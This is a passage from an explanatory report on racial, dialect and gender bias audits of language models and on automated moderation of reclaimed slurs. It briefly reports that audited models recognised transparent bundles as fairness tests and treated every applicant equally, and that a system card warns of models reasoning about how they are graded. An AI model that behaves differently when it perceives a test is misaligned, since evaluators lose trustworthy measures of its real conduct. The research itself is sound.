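| Agrees with a stated stereotype about "black" | 49.6% | 8.1% |
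| Pairs "black" with negative words, guilt or weapons | 64.1% | 91.4% |

An unbiased model would score about 50% in the second row. When the researchers replaced the two words with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the post-trained model's figure fell to 38.5%. When they made clear that they meant colours, it was 93.6%. Internal activations in a smaller version of Llama 3 also suggested that it represented the words as colours. Sun and colleagues infer that the model's safeguards against racism take effect only when it represents the words as racial. When they made the smaller model do this, its share of biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%.

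This weakens the claim that a score of 1 on "black" and "white" measures prejudice against Black people. It does not affect the dialect findings, because the covert prompts in matched guise probing contain neither word.

### From association to conduct

Both methods are open to the objection that nobody uses a chatbot this way. Courts do not sentence people based on a tweet, and employers are not forced to give a secretarial job to one of two applicants. Hofmann and colleagues reply that they deliberately left out other evidence to isolate the effect of dialect, and that employers already use automated tools to analyse applicants' social-media posts. This makes harm plausible but does not show how large it would be, since qualifications or evidence might outweigh dialect in a real case.

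Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their decision test closely mirrors their word test, which limits how far it represents real decisions, and that psychologists still dispute how well implicit bias predicts behaviour even in people. They recommend the word test as a first indicator of where to look. It can't replace a test of the task itself, because in their results GPT-4 was less biased when it judged one person at a time. It agreed that female students should study science in 91% of cases and humanities in 100%. Name-based audits such as that of Gao and colleagues also present one candidate at a time, which may be one reason they find small or reversed racial gaps.

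The word test also gives a model no chance to flag bias in its answers. *Could you be wrong* (2025) reports that ChatGPT pointed out the bias in its own pairings when asked a follow-up question, although GPT-4 had largely failed to detect bias in its answers when Bai and colleagues had it review them. Giving a model time to reason before it answers may also help, but *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the benefit is selective. Follow-up questions don't help when software passes a model's first answer straight to the next step.

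The objection is weaker against tests of tasks that products perform, such as continuing a user's text or labelling its tone. In the 2026 audit of six open-weight models, the models gave the African American English and standard versions of the same tweet different sentiment labels (positive, negative or neutral) in 15% to 53% of pairs, depending on the model. Translation errors may explain some of these differences. A company that used such a model to sort customer messages could still label the same complaint differently depending on the customer's dialect.

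## How the design of an audit changes its result

Audits of the same language model can reach opposite conclusions. Several teams have tested GPT-3.5 with applications that differed only in the applicant's name. Some found that it favoured women and ethnic minorities, while others found that it penalised them. Lukk (2026) argues in *FairFund-Bench* that the way researchers ask the question can cause such disagreements. A later study looked for the same effect in hiring, lending and medical triage but did not find it. However, an applicant's place in the list mattered about as much as any group trait.

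### A reversal in requests for financial aid

Lukk wrote appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education, and varied the names to signal four racial groups and two sexes, producing 600 appeals. Fourteen models rated appeals one at a time from 1 to 5, ranked several side by side, and divided $10,000 among several claimants.

In the ratings, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than white ones, and Hispanic and Asian claimants also scored higher, but by less. In the rankings, Asian claimants placed 0.067 positions below white ones, while Black claimants placed no higher or lower than white ones. So the same models seemed to favour Asian claimants when rating them and penalise them when ranking them.

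The racial gap in the money task depended on how obvious the comparison was. When the appeals were identical except for the names, most models gave everyone the same amount, and the gap averaged $36. When the appeals also described different situations, the gap averaged $121. Claimants who blamed an outside cause, such as a layoff, received $469 more than those whose own choice had caused the problem, a much larger difference than either racial gap.

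### Three formats in hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the reversal extends to decisions that regulators watch more closely. They took twelve profiles without names from each domain of *AgentFairBench* (2026), a public benchmark, and made a version of each profile with each of the 40 names Lukk had used, for a total of 480 versions per domain.

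The study covered five models: Claude Sonnet 5, Qwen3.5-397B, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra and Kimi K3. Each model rated every version from 1 to 5 and made a yes-or-no decision on it, such as whether to shortlist the applicant. The models also ranked applications in bundles of four, with ties allowed. Side experiments brought the total to 40,726 requests. Before collecting data, the researchers fixed their main test, which was whether the difference between Black and white job applicants changes direction when models rank applications instead of rating them.

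Some bundles contained one profile under four names, which makes the purpose obvious. Others disguised the comparison by using four profiles of different quality. A single disguised bundle reveals nothing about race, because the white applicant may rank first simply for having the best résumé. The researchers therefore balanced race, quality and position across many bundles. This invented set of four shows the principle:

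| Bundle | Listed first | Listed second | Listed third | Listed fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | White, best | Black, second best | Hispanic, third best | Asian, weakest |
| B | Black, third best | White, weakest | Asian, best | Hispanic, second best |
| C | Hispanic, weakest | Asian, third best | White, second best | Black, best |
| D | Asian, second best | Hispanic, best | Black, weakest | White, third best |

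Each group appears once at every quality level and once in every position. A model that ranks only by quality gives each group an average rank of 2.5. If it makes one exception and ranks the Black applicant in bundle A below the weaker Hispanic one, the Black applicants' average becomes (3 + 3 + 1 + 4) ÷ 4 = 2.75, a quarter of a position worse than the white applicants' average. Quality cannot explain the difference, because both groups have the same quality levels across the set.

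### No reversal, but an advantage for being listed first

The table shows the main hiring results for Black applicants compared with white ones. Positive numbers favour Black applicants.

| Format | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 5 | +0.047 points | +0.002 to +0.092 |
| Yes-or-no decision | −0.2 percentage points | −0.5 to +0.2 |
| Disguised ranking | +0.03 positions | −0.15 to +0.20 |

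Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons. For each combination of the three domains and three formats, they compared Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with white applicants, and women with men. None of the 36 differences was statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

The main test also found no reversal, but its confidence interval was wide enough to include a reversal as large as Lukk's. Four of the five models rated Black job applicants slightly higher, and the average advantage was about half of what Lukk found. The advantage in lending was almost the same, at 0.045 points, and would have been statistically significant if it had been the only test. Vohra and Ravikiran accept that a reader could see a small, consistent preference in these ratings, and that seems a better reading than neutrality.

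Being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 positions on average, or about one place in every nine lists. This effect was 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic difference in the rankings. The data can't establish which is larger, because the confidence interval for the difference between them includes zero. An employer who listed applicants in order of arrival could still give early applicants an advantage unrelated to merit. If one racial group tended to apply earlier, an audit that ignored position could mistake the effect of list order for racial bias.

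### How small a bias the audit could have missed

"No significant difference" can mean that the model is unbiased or that the test was too weak to detect bias. An audit of only ten applications would find no significant difference for almost any model. Vohra and Ravikiran checked the strength of their test in two main ways.

In one test, the researchers added an artificial racial gap of known size to the triage rankings and ran their usual analysis to see whether it would recover the gap.

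| Planted gap | Recovered gap | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis reliably detected the two larger gaps. It estimated the smaller ones roughly correctly but could not distinguish them from zero, and the biases in dispute are about that small. Planting a gap in the rankings tests only the statistical analysis, not whether the models associated the names with race, which the study did not measure.

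The other check was an equivalence test, which shows whether the data rule out a difference large enough to matter, rather than whether a difference is distinguishable from zero, as in an ordinary test. The researchers chose that size in advance, using Lukk's results of 0.090 rating points and 0.067 rank positions. The hiring ratings passed because the data ruled out a difference larger than 0.084 points.

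The hiring rankings failed the test at first because 150 bundles could rule out only differences above 0.174 positions. The researchers then ran another 600 bundles, which lowered the limit to 0.052, and the rankings passed. They disclosed that they added these bundles after seeing the first result, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than if they had planned the larger sample from the start. In lending and triage, the smallest ranking gaps they could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, so a penalty as large as Lukk's could go undetected there.

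Vohra and Ravikiran also ran Lukk's own appeals on the five models. Both of his effects reappeared in the same direction, but neither was distinguishable from zero, so something in the aid appeals may produce the reversal. The ranking task may also be a cause, because Lukk's required a strict order and theirs allowed ties. A model that must rank identical applications has to choose arbitrarily, and position can then influence the choice.

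### A false racial gap inside the audit

Vohra and Ravikiran also tested whether rewording the instructions would change the ratings, and at first the effect seemed large. Under the original wording, applications with Black names averaged 3.20 points and those with white names 3.15. Under one new wording, the averages were 3.01 and 3.43.

The cause was a mistake in how the researchers had assigned names to résumés. To save requests, they had used only some of the possible combinations, and their rotation schedule kept giving the same résumés the same subset of names. Black names therefore ended up on weaker résumés. Under the original instructions, those résumés had already scored 0.43 points lower than the ones with white names, which accounts for the whole gap. When the researchers gave each résumé an equal share of names from every group, the average scores were 3.23 for Black names and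 3.17 for white names.

The researchers reported the mistake in full. Paired applications are supposed to prevent this error, but it arose in a small follow-up experiment even though the main experiment was properly balanced. A less careful team could have published the result as proof that a slight rewording makes models racist.

### When a model recognises the test

Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models the earlier requests in a new session and asked what each was for. The models nearly always recognised the transparent bundles, in which only the names differed, as fairness tests. They also ranked all four applicants in these bundles equally every time.

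Lukk suggested that models might split money equally because they notice a bias test or because the prompts resemble bias tests from their training. He also offered a more charitable explanation, that equal treatment is correct when nothing relevant differs. In his data, the models split money equally when only the names differed but rarely when the cause of the hardship did. He took this as a sign that the behaviour was specific to race and gender, but a cause of hardship can be relevant to the decision. Vohra and Ravikiran used a better comparison, with applicants who differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, and the models treated those applicants equally too. However, the models also took these comparisons for fairness tests, so the experiment cannot show whether they were responding to a perceived test or just being consistent.

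A perfect score on a transparent test is weak evidence about real use. Real applicants almost never submit identical applications, so a tie between four copies of one résumé doesn't show how the model weighs a strong application from one group against a slightly stronger one from another. The disguised bundles are more informative because the models have to choose between unequal applications and seldom identify the test's purpose.

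### Why larger audits still find gaps

The 14-model résumé audit by Gao and colleagues found that most models released since 2024 slightly favoured Black candidates. That seems to conflict with Vohra and Ravikiran's null result for yes-or-no decisions, although both teams showed the models one applicant at a time. Gao and colleagues had a much larger sample, with 24,024 pairs per model, while Vohra and Ravikiran had 120 hiring decisions per racial group for each model. At that size, one changed answer moves a model's callback gap by 0.83 percentage points. The gap Vohra and Ravikiran reported across all five of their models, −0.2 points, amounts to about one decision in 600.

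The variety of applications probably matters more than the number of requests, because a slight preference can change a yes-or-no answer only for an applicant close to the cutoff. Twelve résumés may include hardly any borderline cases, and repeating them under more names would not add many. Gao and colleagues built their pairs around 6,006 job postings, which gave a small preference far more chances to change a decision. Ratings can show a preference too weak to change a decision, and Vohra and Ravikiran's ratings point in the same direction as Gao and colleagues' results.

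The two audits also tested mostly different models, with only Qwen3.5-397B in common. It favoured Black candidates by 1.04 points in the larger audit and rated them slightly higher in the smaller one, though the smaller audit's difference could be due to chance. The teams took their names from different lists, which may signal class differently. Vohra and Ravikiran's prompts, unlike those of Gao and colleagues, gave the model neither a role nor an employer. *AgentFairBench* warns that an estimate of bias is only as informative as the context in the prompt, citing Karvonen and Marks's finding that realistic company details revealed gaps that did not appear with simple prompts.

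Averaging can also hide a bias. *AgentFairBench* describes an audit in which Jiafu An and colleagues randomised the identities on about 361,000 résumés and found that the direction of bias varied between groups. According to Lukk, the audit found a preference for women and a penalty for Black men. Vohra and Ravikiran's planned comparisons pooled Black men with Black women, so opposite effects on the two groups could have cancelled out.

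These differences are enough to explain the conflict, but measuring how much each contributes requires changing them one at a time. Running the five newer models on Gao and colleagues' pairs would be a good start.

### How ChatGPT's answers vary with the user's name

Far more people use a chatbot to write their own résumé than to screen other people's. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) examined whether ChatGPT treats users differently according to their names. ChatGPT can remember a user's name from an earlier chat, and at the time it had access to the name in about 15% of a user's chats.

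The OpenAI team used real requests instead of invented applications. Software removed personal details from the opening messages of ChatGPT Plus users and sorted 1.1 million of them into 66 tasks, such as writing a story or debugging code. The team then had six OpenAI models answer these messages as if the users had different names.

Auditors can easily count hiring decisions, but they need a judge to evaluate stories and advice. The researchers used GPT-4o as the judge, giving it a request with two answers and asking whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would represent a harmful stereotype. They didn't tell it which answer had gone to which name, because an earlier version with this information labeled nearly every difference a stereotype.

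Chance also produces pairs that look stereotyped. One user asked for project ideas for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If ChatGPT picks between these at random, a quarter of all pairs will give education to the woman and engineering to the man, and another quarter will do the opposite. The study therefore used a net rate:

net rate = share of pairs that fit the stereotype − share of pairs that reverse it

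With random choices, this is 25% − 25% = 0. If women get the education answer 60% of the time and men 40%, it is (0.6 × 0.6) − (0.4 × 0.4) = 0.20, or 20%.

The net rate for gender across ordinary English chats was below 0.1% for every model. It was higher for open-ended tasks. GPT-3.5 exceeded 2% when writing stories, while all the other models stayed below 1% on every task. The researchers found no significant differences in answer quality by gender or race.

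They also compared four models before and after reinforcement learning, the stage of post-training that rewards preferred answers. Harmful gender stereotypes were roughly 3 to 12 times as common before this stage as after it. The résumé audits lack this kind of before-and-after comparison. The result supports the idea that post-training changes how models respond to names, but it doesn't show that post-training reversed their preferences in hiring.

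The gender results are more reliable than the racial ones. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with people's average ratings at 0.86 for gender but at 0.67 for comparisons between Black and white names and 0.34 for Hispanic and white names. A low rate of racial stereotypes may therefore be partly due to GPT-4o classifying stereotypes differently from people.

In these results, stereotypes were about twice as common when the name came from ChatGPT's memory as when it came from the user's custom instructions. This might be because the custom instructions came with a system message telling the model that the user's profile was irrelevant to 99% of requests.

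The study is more realistic than any of the decision audits because it uses real requests, but it changes only the name, which leaves out many of the ways people differ. Men and women may ask for different things, and speakers of different dialects phrase their requests differently. The study also replays only the opening message, so it misses anything that develops as a chatbot adapts to one person.

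### What OpenAI's system cards report

OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, the safety report it published with the model, devotes its bias section to a harder version of the name test. A user gives a typically male or female name and then asks for something, such as a fairy tale. The test has more than 600 prompts, which OpenAI chose because they had produced high rates of bias in GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o still grades the responses.

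OpenAI considers these prompts about ten times as difficult as normal use, so it divides the result by ten. The published scores, where lower is better, are 0.0128 for GPT-5.1, 0.0100 for GPT-5.2, 0.0088 for GPT-5.4 and 0.0112 for GPT-5.5. According to the card, GPT-5.5 is on par with GPT-5.1 and within the confidence intervals of the other two, so the scores show no clear progress from late 2025 to spring 2026.

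They are also hard to interpret. GPT-5.5's score, read as a proportion, is 1.1%, more than ten times the ceiling that Eloundou and colleagues reported for ordinary chats. This suggests that dividing by ten is not a reliable way to estimate bias in normal use. It doesn't prove that ChatGPT became more biased, because the prompts differ and the user now states the name just before the request. Prompts chosen because they exposed an older model's faults could also miss new ones.

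OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 describes the same test but presents the scores only in a chart. Neither card's bias section covers race or decisions about applicants, so an employer would learn nothing from either section about using these models to screen résumés. Elsewhere, the GPT-5.6 card warns that when a model reasons about how it will be graded, the result can be as unreliable as one from a test the model saw in training. The bias section does not report how often the model reasoned this way in the name test.

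### What a defensible audit needs

Vohra and Ravikiran recommend using several question formats, planting a known disparity, and checking that every subsample gives each group equally strong applications. The last step takes little effort and would have caught their own mistake before they gave any model a résumé.

An auditor should also test the tool in the form the employer uses, including the real job description, the company's instructions and the model's settings. When Vohra and Ravikiran let two models reason before answering, the advantage for Black names in hiring ratings fell from 0.075 to 0.009 points. The test was small and exploratory, but it gives reason to doubt that results from one setting hold in another. Raman and colleagues propose that deployers do the testing, which makes sense here because the employer has the prompt and a supply of realistic applications.

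The sample must be large enough for the bias that matters, and the auditor should choose that size before seeing any results. For yes-or-no decisions on pairs, a standard approximation for an 80% chance of detecting a real gap at the 5% level is:

pairs needed ≈ 7.84 × (share of pairs with different answers) ÷ (callback gap)²

In Gao and colleagues' audit, GPT-3.5-turbo gave different answers within 5.8% of pairs. At that rate, detecting a gap of one percentage point takes about 4,500 pairs, and detecting a gap of half a point takes about 18,000. The pairs should come from many different applications, including borderline ones, because thousands of copies of a dozen résumés would be less informative. If the audit finds no gap, the report should give the largest gap consistent with the data.

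Auditors should draw names from more than one list, and some tests should signal group membership in other ways, such as dialect or the college an applicant attended. Where the tool compares applicants side by side, auditors should rotate their order and report the effect of position next to the effect of race. They also need separate samples for combinations of race and gender, such as Black men.

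Other researchers also need enough material to check an audit. Lukk and Vohra and Ravikiran released their code and the models' raw answers. Eloundou and colleagues could not share private chats, but they published the system message that passes a user's name to the model, so outsiders can run a similar test on their own prompts.

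## Automated moderation of reclaimed slurs

A reclaimed slur is one that members of the targeted group use among themselves in pride or fellowship. Moderation software often mistakes it for an attack and removes posts by the people hate speech rules are meant to protect. In a 2026 audit of eight language-model systems, the systems' labels matched community members' labels little better than chance, and sometimes worse than chance. The community members also disagreed widely with one another, which limits how closely any system could match them.

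### One word, opposite meanings

*IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis et al., 2026) examines the n-word, the f-word and the b-word, slurs that some Black people, LGBTQIA+ people and women have reclaimed. It distinguishes between pride reclamation and insular reclamation. In pride reclamation, the word becomes an acceptable name for the group, as "queer" has. In insular reclamation, members use the word with each other to show camaraderie, but it remains unacceptable as a name for the group.

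The meaning therefore depends on who is speaking, to whom and why, and a short post may contain none of this information. The three words also differ in how acceptable they are. The b-word appears in restaurant names and on lip balm, while people can still lose their jobs for using the n-word. Some uses have nothing to do with any group. A few posts in the study used the f-word to mean cigarettes, as British speakers do, and at least one used the b-word to mean a dog.

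Group members differ on which uses of slurs they find acceptable. One trans interviewee did not reclaim the f-word, regarding it as belonging more to cisgender gay men. Another interviewee heard more malice in the n-word when it ended in "-er" than when it ended in "-a".

### From word lists to written policies

*Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) describes early moderation tools as working much like a find-and-replace function. They removed posts containing listed words, and users evaded them by changing a letter. Platforms then turned to classifiers trained on posts that people had labelled according to company guidelines. A change of policy could require new labels and more training.

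In the newest approach, which Palla and colleagues call policy-as-prompt, the company puts its policy into a large language model's prompt along with the post. The company can then change a rule by editing a sentence, which is much faster, but the wording has to convey everything that thousands of labelled examples used to. Small changes in format, such as using bullet points instead of paragraphs, can also change the model's answers.

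Perspective API, the best-known classifier, will close after December 31, 2026. Google's subsidiary Jigsaw offers it for free, and its users include The New York Times. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reports that it handled 500 million requests a day in 2021. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw cites falling demand for a standalone tool and offers no direct help with migration. Possible replacements include OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model that applies a customer's written policy and explains each decision.

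### What commercial filters flag

In 2024, Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries to Perspective and four other moderation services, from OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In one experiment, they changed one word in each sentence to make it about a minority instead of a majority group, then compared the hate scores. Terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised the scores most consistently. "Gay" raised them by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.05 for the broader term "LGBTQ+".

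The researchers also examined a sample of harmless posts that the services had wrongly flagged. Reclaimed language accounted for 10% of the errors by OpenAI's service, 6% of Amazon's and 4% of Microsoft's, but none of Google's or Perspective's. These percentages do not show how often a service flags reclaimed language, because that also depends on how many such posts it received.

The experiment tested tools that platforms can buy, not the decisions of any platform. Users' reports come closer to those decisions but are hard to check. One of Chance and colleagues' interviewees lost a Facebook Marketplace account and blamed the word "trans" in their profile. In the human rights report *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, Wisniak (2025) expects language models to remove too much content from marginalised groups and too little content that reflects dominant views. That forecast relies heavily on known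 biases in training data. Records of removals and successful appeals, broken down by community, would be stronger evidence.

### Disagreement within the communities

Developers who want fairer labels often recruit annotators from the targeted group. Chance and colleagues recruited theirs through organisations such as Black in AI and Queer in AI to label 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs. Annotators judged whether the slur in each post would be reclaimed if the author belonged to the group. They also said whether they would want a moderation model to report the post, first assuming the author was a member and then assuming the author was an outsider.

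The annotators agreed very little about which uses of the slurs were reclaimed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement expected by chance, was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.10 for the f-word and −0.025 for the n-word. Researchers consider 0.8 high. The annotators were few and mostly familiar with AI research, so they do not represent their communities. Even so, their answers show that members of a group do not necessarily share a view of the slurs used against it.

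Chance and colleagues then compared the annotators' wishes with Perspective's scores:

average gap = average of |share of annotators who would report the post − Perspective's score|

If two of six annotators would report a post and Perspective scores it 0.75, the gap is |0.33 − 0.75| = 0.42. A smaller gap means closer agreement.

| Slur | Average gap if the author is a member | Average gap if the author is an outsider |
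|---|---|---|
| n-word | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| f-word | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| b-word | 0.18 | 0.22 |

Perspective's scores for posts containing the n-word matched the annotators' wishes fairly well when an outsider wrote the post, but poorly when a Black person did. Perspective scored every post containing the word at 0.40 or higher. The comparison treats these scores as probabilities, which may not be quite right, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

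### An audit in five layers

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested possible successors to Perspective on the same 300 posts, each labelled by at least five annotators from the relevant community. They compared four moderation tools with four general-purpose models, using Perspective as a baseline.

| Moderation tool | Main output | Matching general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
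| OpenAI's Omni-Moderation | Scores for categories such as hate and harassment | GPT-4o |
| Meta's LlamaGuard 3 | Safe or unsafe, with a hazard category | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Google's ShieldGemma | Probability that a text breaks a written policy | Gemma 2 9B |
| AllenAI's WildGuard | Whether a request is harmful | WildChat |

The audit has five layers:

- The policy layer examines what each tool's rules imply about reclaimed slurs.
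- The decision layer compares the systems' labels with the annotators' majority view.
- The reasoning layer analyses the explanations that some systems give.
- The disparity layer compares results for the three slurs.
- The steering layer tests whether definitions in the prompt change the outcome.

LlamaGuard 3 flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and f-word at high rates, usually as hate, even though they fall outside its definition of that category. The definition covers content that "demeans or dehumanizes people" because of a personal characteristic, and using a slur to express fellowship within a group does neither. ShieldGemma's policy is more ambiguous because it names racial slurs as a violation but permits positive references to a protected group.

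For the decision layer, Chance and Chang used Cohen's kappa and F1. Cohen's kappa measures how far two sets of labels agree beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Here, precision is the share of posts labelled reclaimed that were in fact reclaimed, and recall is the share of reclaimed posts that the system labelled as such.

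For the three slurs combined, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. It was highest for the b-word, and on the n-word it was negative for every system except Llama 3 (0.04). A program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right about 59% of the time, because that share of the posts counted as reclaimed. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation were more accurate than that, and only when the prompt included definitions.

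WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post and nearly all the others as harmful, so its F1 was zero. The researchers had expected general-purpose models to do better than specialised ones, but found no consistent pattern. ShieldGemma outperformed Gemma 2, while GPT-4o slightly outperformed Omni-Moderation. Whether a reclaimed post stays up can therefore depend on which vendor the platform uses.

Chance and Chang conclude that all the systems fail most on language reclaimed by Black communities. Their kappa values are weak evidence for this because the annotators agreed on the n-word no more than chance would predict. A majority vote among people who disagree that much is an unreliable standard, so no system could be expected to match it well. With only 100 posts per slur, a slightly negative kappa is also hard to distinguish from zero. The 0.42 gap in Perspective's scores is better evidence of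 a problem for Black users, since annotators agreed somewhat more about whether to report a Black author's post. Covert dialect bias may add to the problem when those posts are in African American English.

### Adding definitions to the prompt

The researchers tried to improve the results by explaining the distinction to the models. Their basic prompt asked for a label of "reclaimed" or "derogatory" without defining either term. A longer prompt defined reclaimed use as an expression of pride, camaraderie or in-group identity, and derogatory use as disparaging or expressing a low opinion. For ShieldGemma, they added a line to its hate speech policy saying that reclaimed language was not a violation.

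F1 rose for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation, Gemma 2 and ShieldGemma but fell for Llama 3 and WildChat. The researchers could not steer LlamaGuard 3 or WildGuard this way, and argue that the tools whose policies are hardest to inspect are also the hardest to correct. That claim may be too strong for Meta's LlamaGuard 3. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) describes Llama Guard as taking its list of harm categories as an input, so a platform might be able to rewrite that list, though the audit didn't test this.

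The definitions changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. Explanations written without the definitions mentioned features of the post, such as emoji, hashtags or an affectionate tone, while those written with them mostly repeated the prompt's vocabulary, whichever label the model had chosen. "Reclamatory", a word that appeared only in the longer prompt, became the most characteristic term in explanations of why an n-word post was derogatory. Such explanations would restate the policy for a moderator but show little about how the model had applied it to the post.

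Unlike the basic prompt, the longer prompt also told the models to assume, as the annotators had, that the author belonged to the group. Some of the improvement may therefore come from that assumption rather than the definitions, and the audit cannot separate the two effects.

### How a score can rise without better judgment

ShieldGemma's F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64 after the change to its policy, mainly because it flagged fewer posts of both kinds, reclaimed and derogatory. The average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so the change was somewhat selective overall. For the n-word, however, the probability fell almost equally, by 0.15 for reclaimed posts and 0.13 for derogatory ones, and F1 still rose by 0.29.

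For example, suppose a tool gives ten posts violation scores and flags any above 0.5. The six posts that use reclaimed slurs score 0.72, 0.58, 0.56, 0.54, 0.46 and 0.42, and the four abusive posts score 0.75, 0.59, 0.55 and 0.44. A new sentence in the policy then lowers every score by 0.10.

| Result | Original scores | Every score 0.10 lower |
|---|---|---|
| Reclaimed posts left up | 2 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
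| Abusive posts left up | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Precision | 2 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.67 | 5 ÷ 8 ≈ 0.63 |
| Recall | 2 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.33 | 5 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.83 |
| F1 | 0.44 | 0.71 |

F1 improves greatly, but the tool still ranks the posts in the same order from most to least suspicious, so it is no better at distinguishing abusive posts from reclaimed ones. The change clears three reclaimed posts but also lets through two more abusive ones. A tool that distinguished them better would give reclaimed posts lower scores and keep the scores of abusive posts high.

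This scores well on F1 because the metric doesn't count abusive posts that the tool correctly flags, and because most posts in the set are reclaimed. Leaving up all ten would score higher, at 0.75. In the real corpus, where 59% of posts are reclaimed, a tool that never flagged anything would have an F1 of about 0.74, well above ShieldGemma's 0.64.

### Small data and forced labels

Three hundred English posts are enough to show how WildGuard behaves but too few to compare slurs precisely. The tested models date from around 2024, and newer ones may follow a written policy more closely. The prompts included only the text of each post, without the author's profile or the surrounding conversation.

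Chance and Chang also had to convert very different outputs into one label. They counted a harmful verdict from WildGuard as "derogatory", although its developers designed it mainly to check people's requests to chatbots. LlamaGuard 3 and ShieldGemma judge whether content breaks a policy, not whether a slur is reclaimed. WildGuard's zero therefore shows that it is unsuited to this task, but not that it fails at its intended one.

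Annotators could choose pride reclamation, insular reclamation or neither. Chance and Chang also lost detail by merging the two kinds of reclamation and treating "neither" as derogatory. Under that scheme, a post that uses the f-word to mean cigarettes can count as derogatory, and a tool that reasonably doesn't flag it is marked wrong.

### Telling the system who is speaking

If a slur's meaning depends on the speaker, a platform could give its model information about the author. A 2026 competition explored this with 4,983 posts about LGBTQ+ topics in Italian, Spanish and English. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta et al., 2026) reports that annotators agreed fairly well about reclamation in the Italian posts (an alpha of 0.60), less in the Spanish (0.30) and little in the English (0.16). Only the Italian and Spanish posts came with their authors' biographies. Knowing the author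 may have helped annotators agree, but the annotators and sources also differed between languages.

Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, had a language model guess from each tweet and its author's biography whether the author seemed to belong to the LGBTQ+ community or support it. They trained a second model on these guesses and combined it with a classifier for reclaimed slurs. Together they scored an average F1 of 0.88 in Italian and 0.64 in Spanish, compared with 0.90 and 0.67 for an ordinary classifier. Neither difference was statistically significant. The ordinary classifier had also read the biographies, so the experiment shows only that adding a guess about identity did not improve detection.

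Guessing users' sexuality from their profiles would be troubling even if it worked. Platforms might do it in countries where exposure is dangerous, and community members whose profiles lacked the expected information would get less protection. Tedeschini and Fasulo acknowledge the risks to privacy and consent. Chance and colleagues reject predicting authors' identities altogether because it would support surveillance.

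### When leniency lets abuse through

A platform could instead stop flagging these words, but the consequences depend on how people there use them. In the MultiPRIDE collection, only 19% of the Italian posts, 15% of the Spanish and 9% of the English used the words in a reclaimed way. A tool that never flagged anything would have an F1 of about 0.16 on the English posts, compared with 0.74 on Chance and Chang's corpus. Many of the MultiPRIDE posts that were not reclaimed are abusive, though some are from people describing insults they have received. A rule that looks generous in one collection could therefore expose people to a lot of hostility in another.

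Members of a group can also use its slurs to hurt each other. An exemption for in-group speech would protect that abuse, and outsiders could pose as members to qualify. One interviewee in Chance and colleagues' study did not know whether removing a post to spare one reader would be worth the harm to others who used the word differently.

Much abuse contains no slurs, so moderating slurs strictly doesn't solve the problem of abuse either. Hartmann and colleagues tested Perspective on ToxiGen, a partly machine-written collection of mostly implicit hate, and found that it missed 75.4% of the hateful statements and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless ones. On HateXplain, a collection of short and explicit posts, it missed 20.6% of the hateful posts and wrongly flagged 42.3% of the harmless ones. Moving the tool's threshold would not correct both its leniency with coded hostility and its harshness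 with offensive vocabulary, because reducing one kind of error would increase the other.

Some platforms let each reader set the threshold for filtering offensive language, so the company does not have to choose one standard for everyone. But a filter that hides the n-word also hides friendly conversations in which Black users say it, because it does not distinguish those conversations from abuse.

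### Who applies the rule

Written policies could give communities more control, since volunteers who cannot retrain a classifier can still edit a sentence. Neumann and colleagues doubt that this is enough, though their arguments concern likely effects and are not based on findings from a forum that tried it. The developer's instructions to the model take priority over the community's. Users may also find wording that stops the model from applying the rule. Over time, moderators might rewrite their rules to suit the model and lose the knowledge of their community that they gained by applying the rules themselves.

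Neumann and colleagues would limit language models to assisting human decisions, and want users to be able to contest the results. Chance and Chang similarly propose automating only the categories where the speaker's identity doesn't matter, and sending the rest to people. Human review fits the evidence on reclaimed slurs, but it would give human moderators more work when many large platforms have cut their number. Moderators will also disagree about these posts, but unlike the audited tools, they can read the whole thread, ask the author what they meant and change the decision.

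## AI features that clashed with community rules on Wikipedia and Reddit

Volunteers write and enforce most everyday rules on Wikipedia and Reddit but own neither site. The nonprofit Wikimedia Foundation runs Wikipedia's servers and develops its software, and Reddit is a commercial company. Wikipedia's editors stopped a trial of machine-written summaries in June 2025 and banned most AI writing from English-language articles nine months later. Reddit's moderators had less control, and in October 2025 they could not switch off an AI feature that suggested heroin for pain.

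### The summaries that Wikipedia's editors rejected

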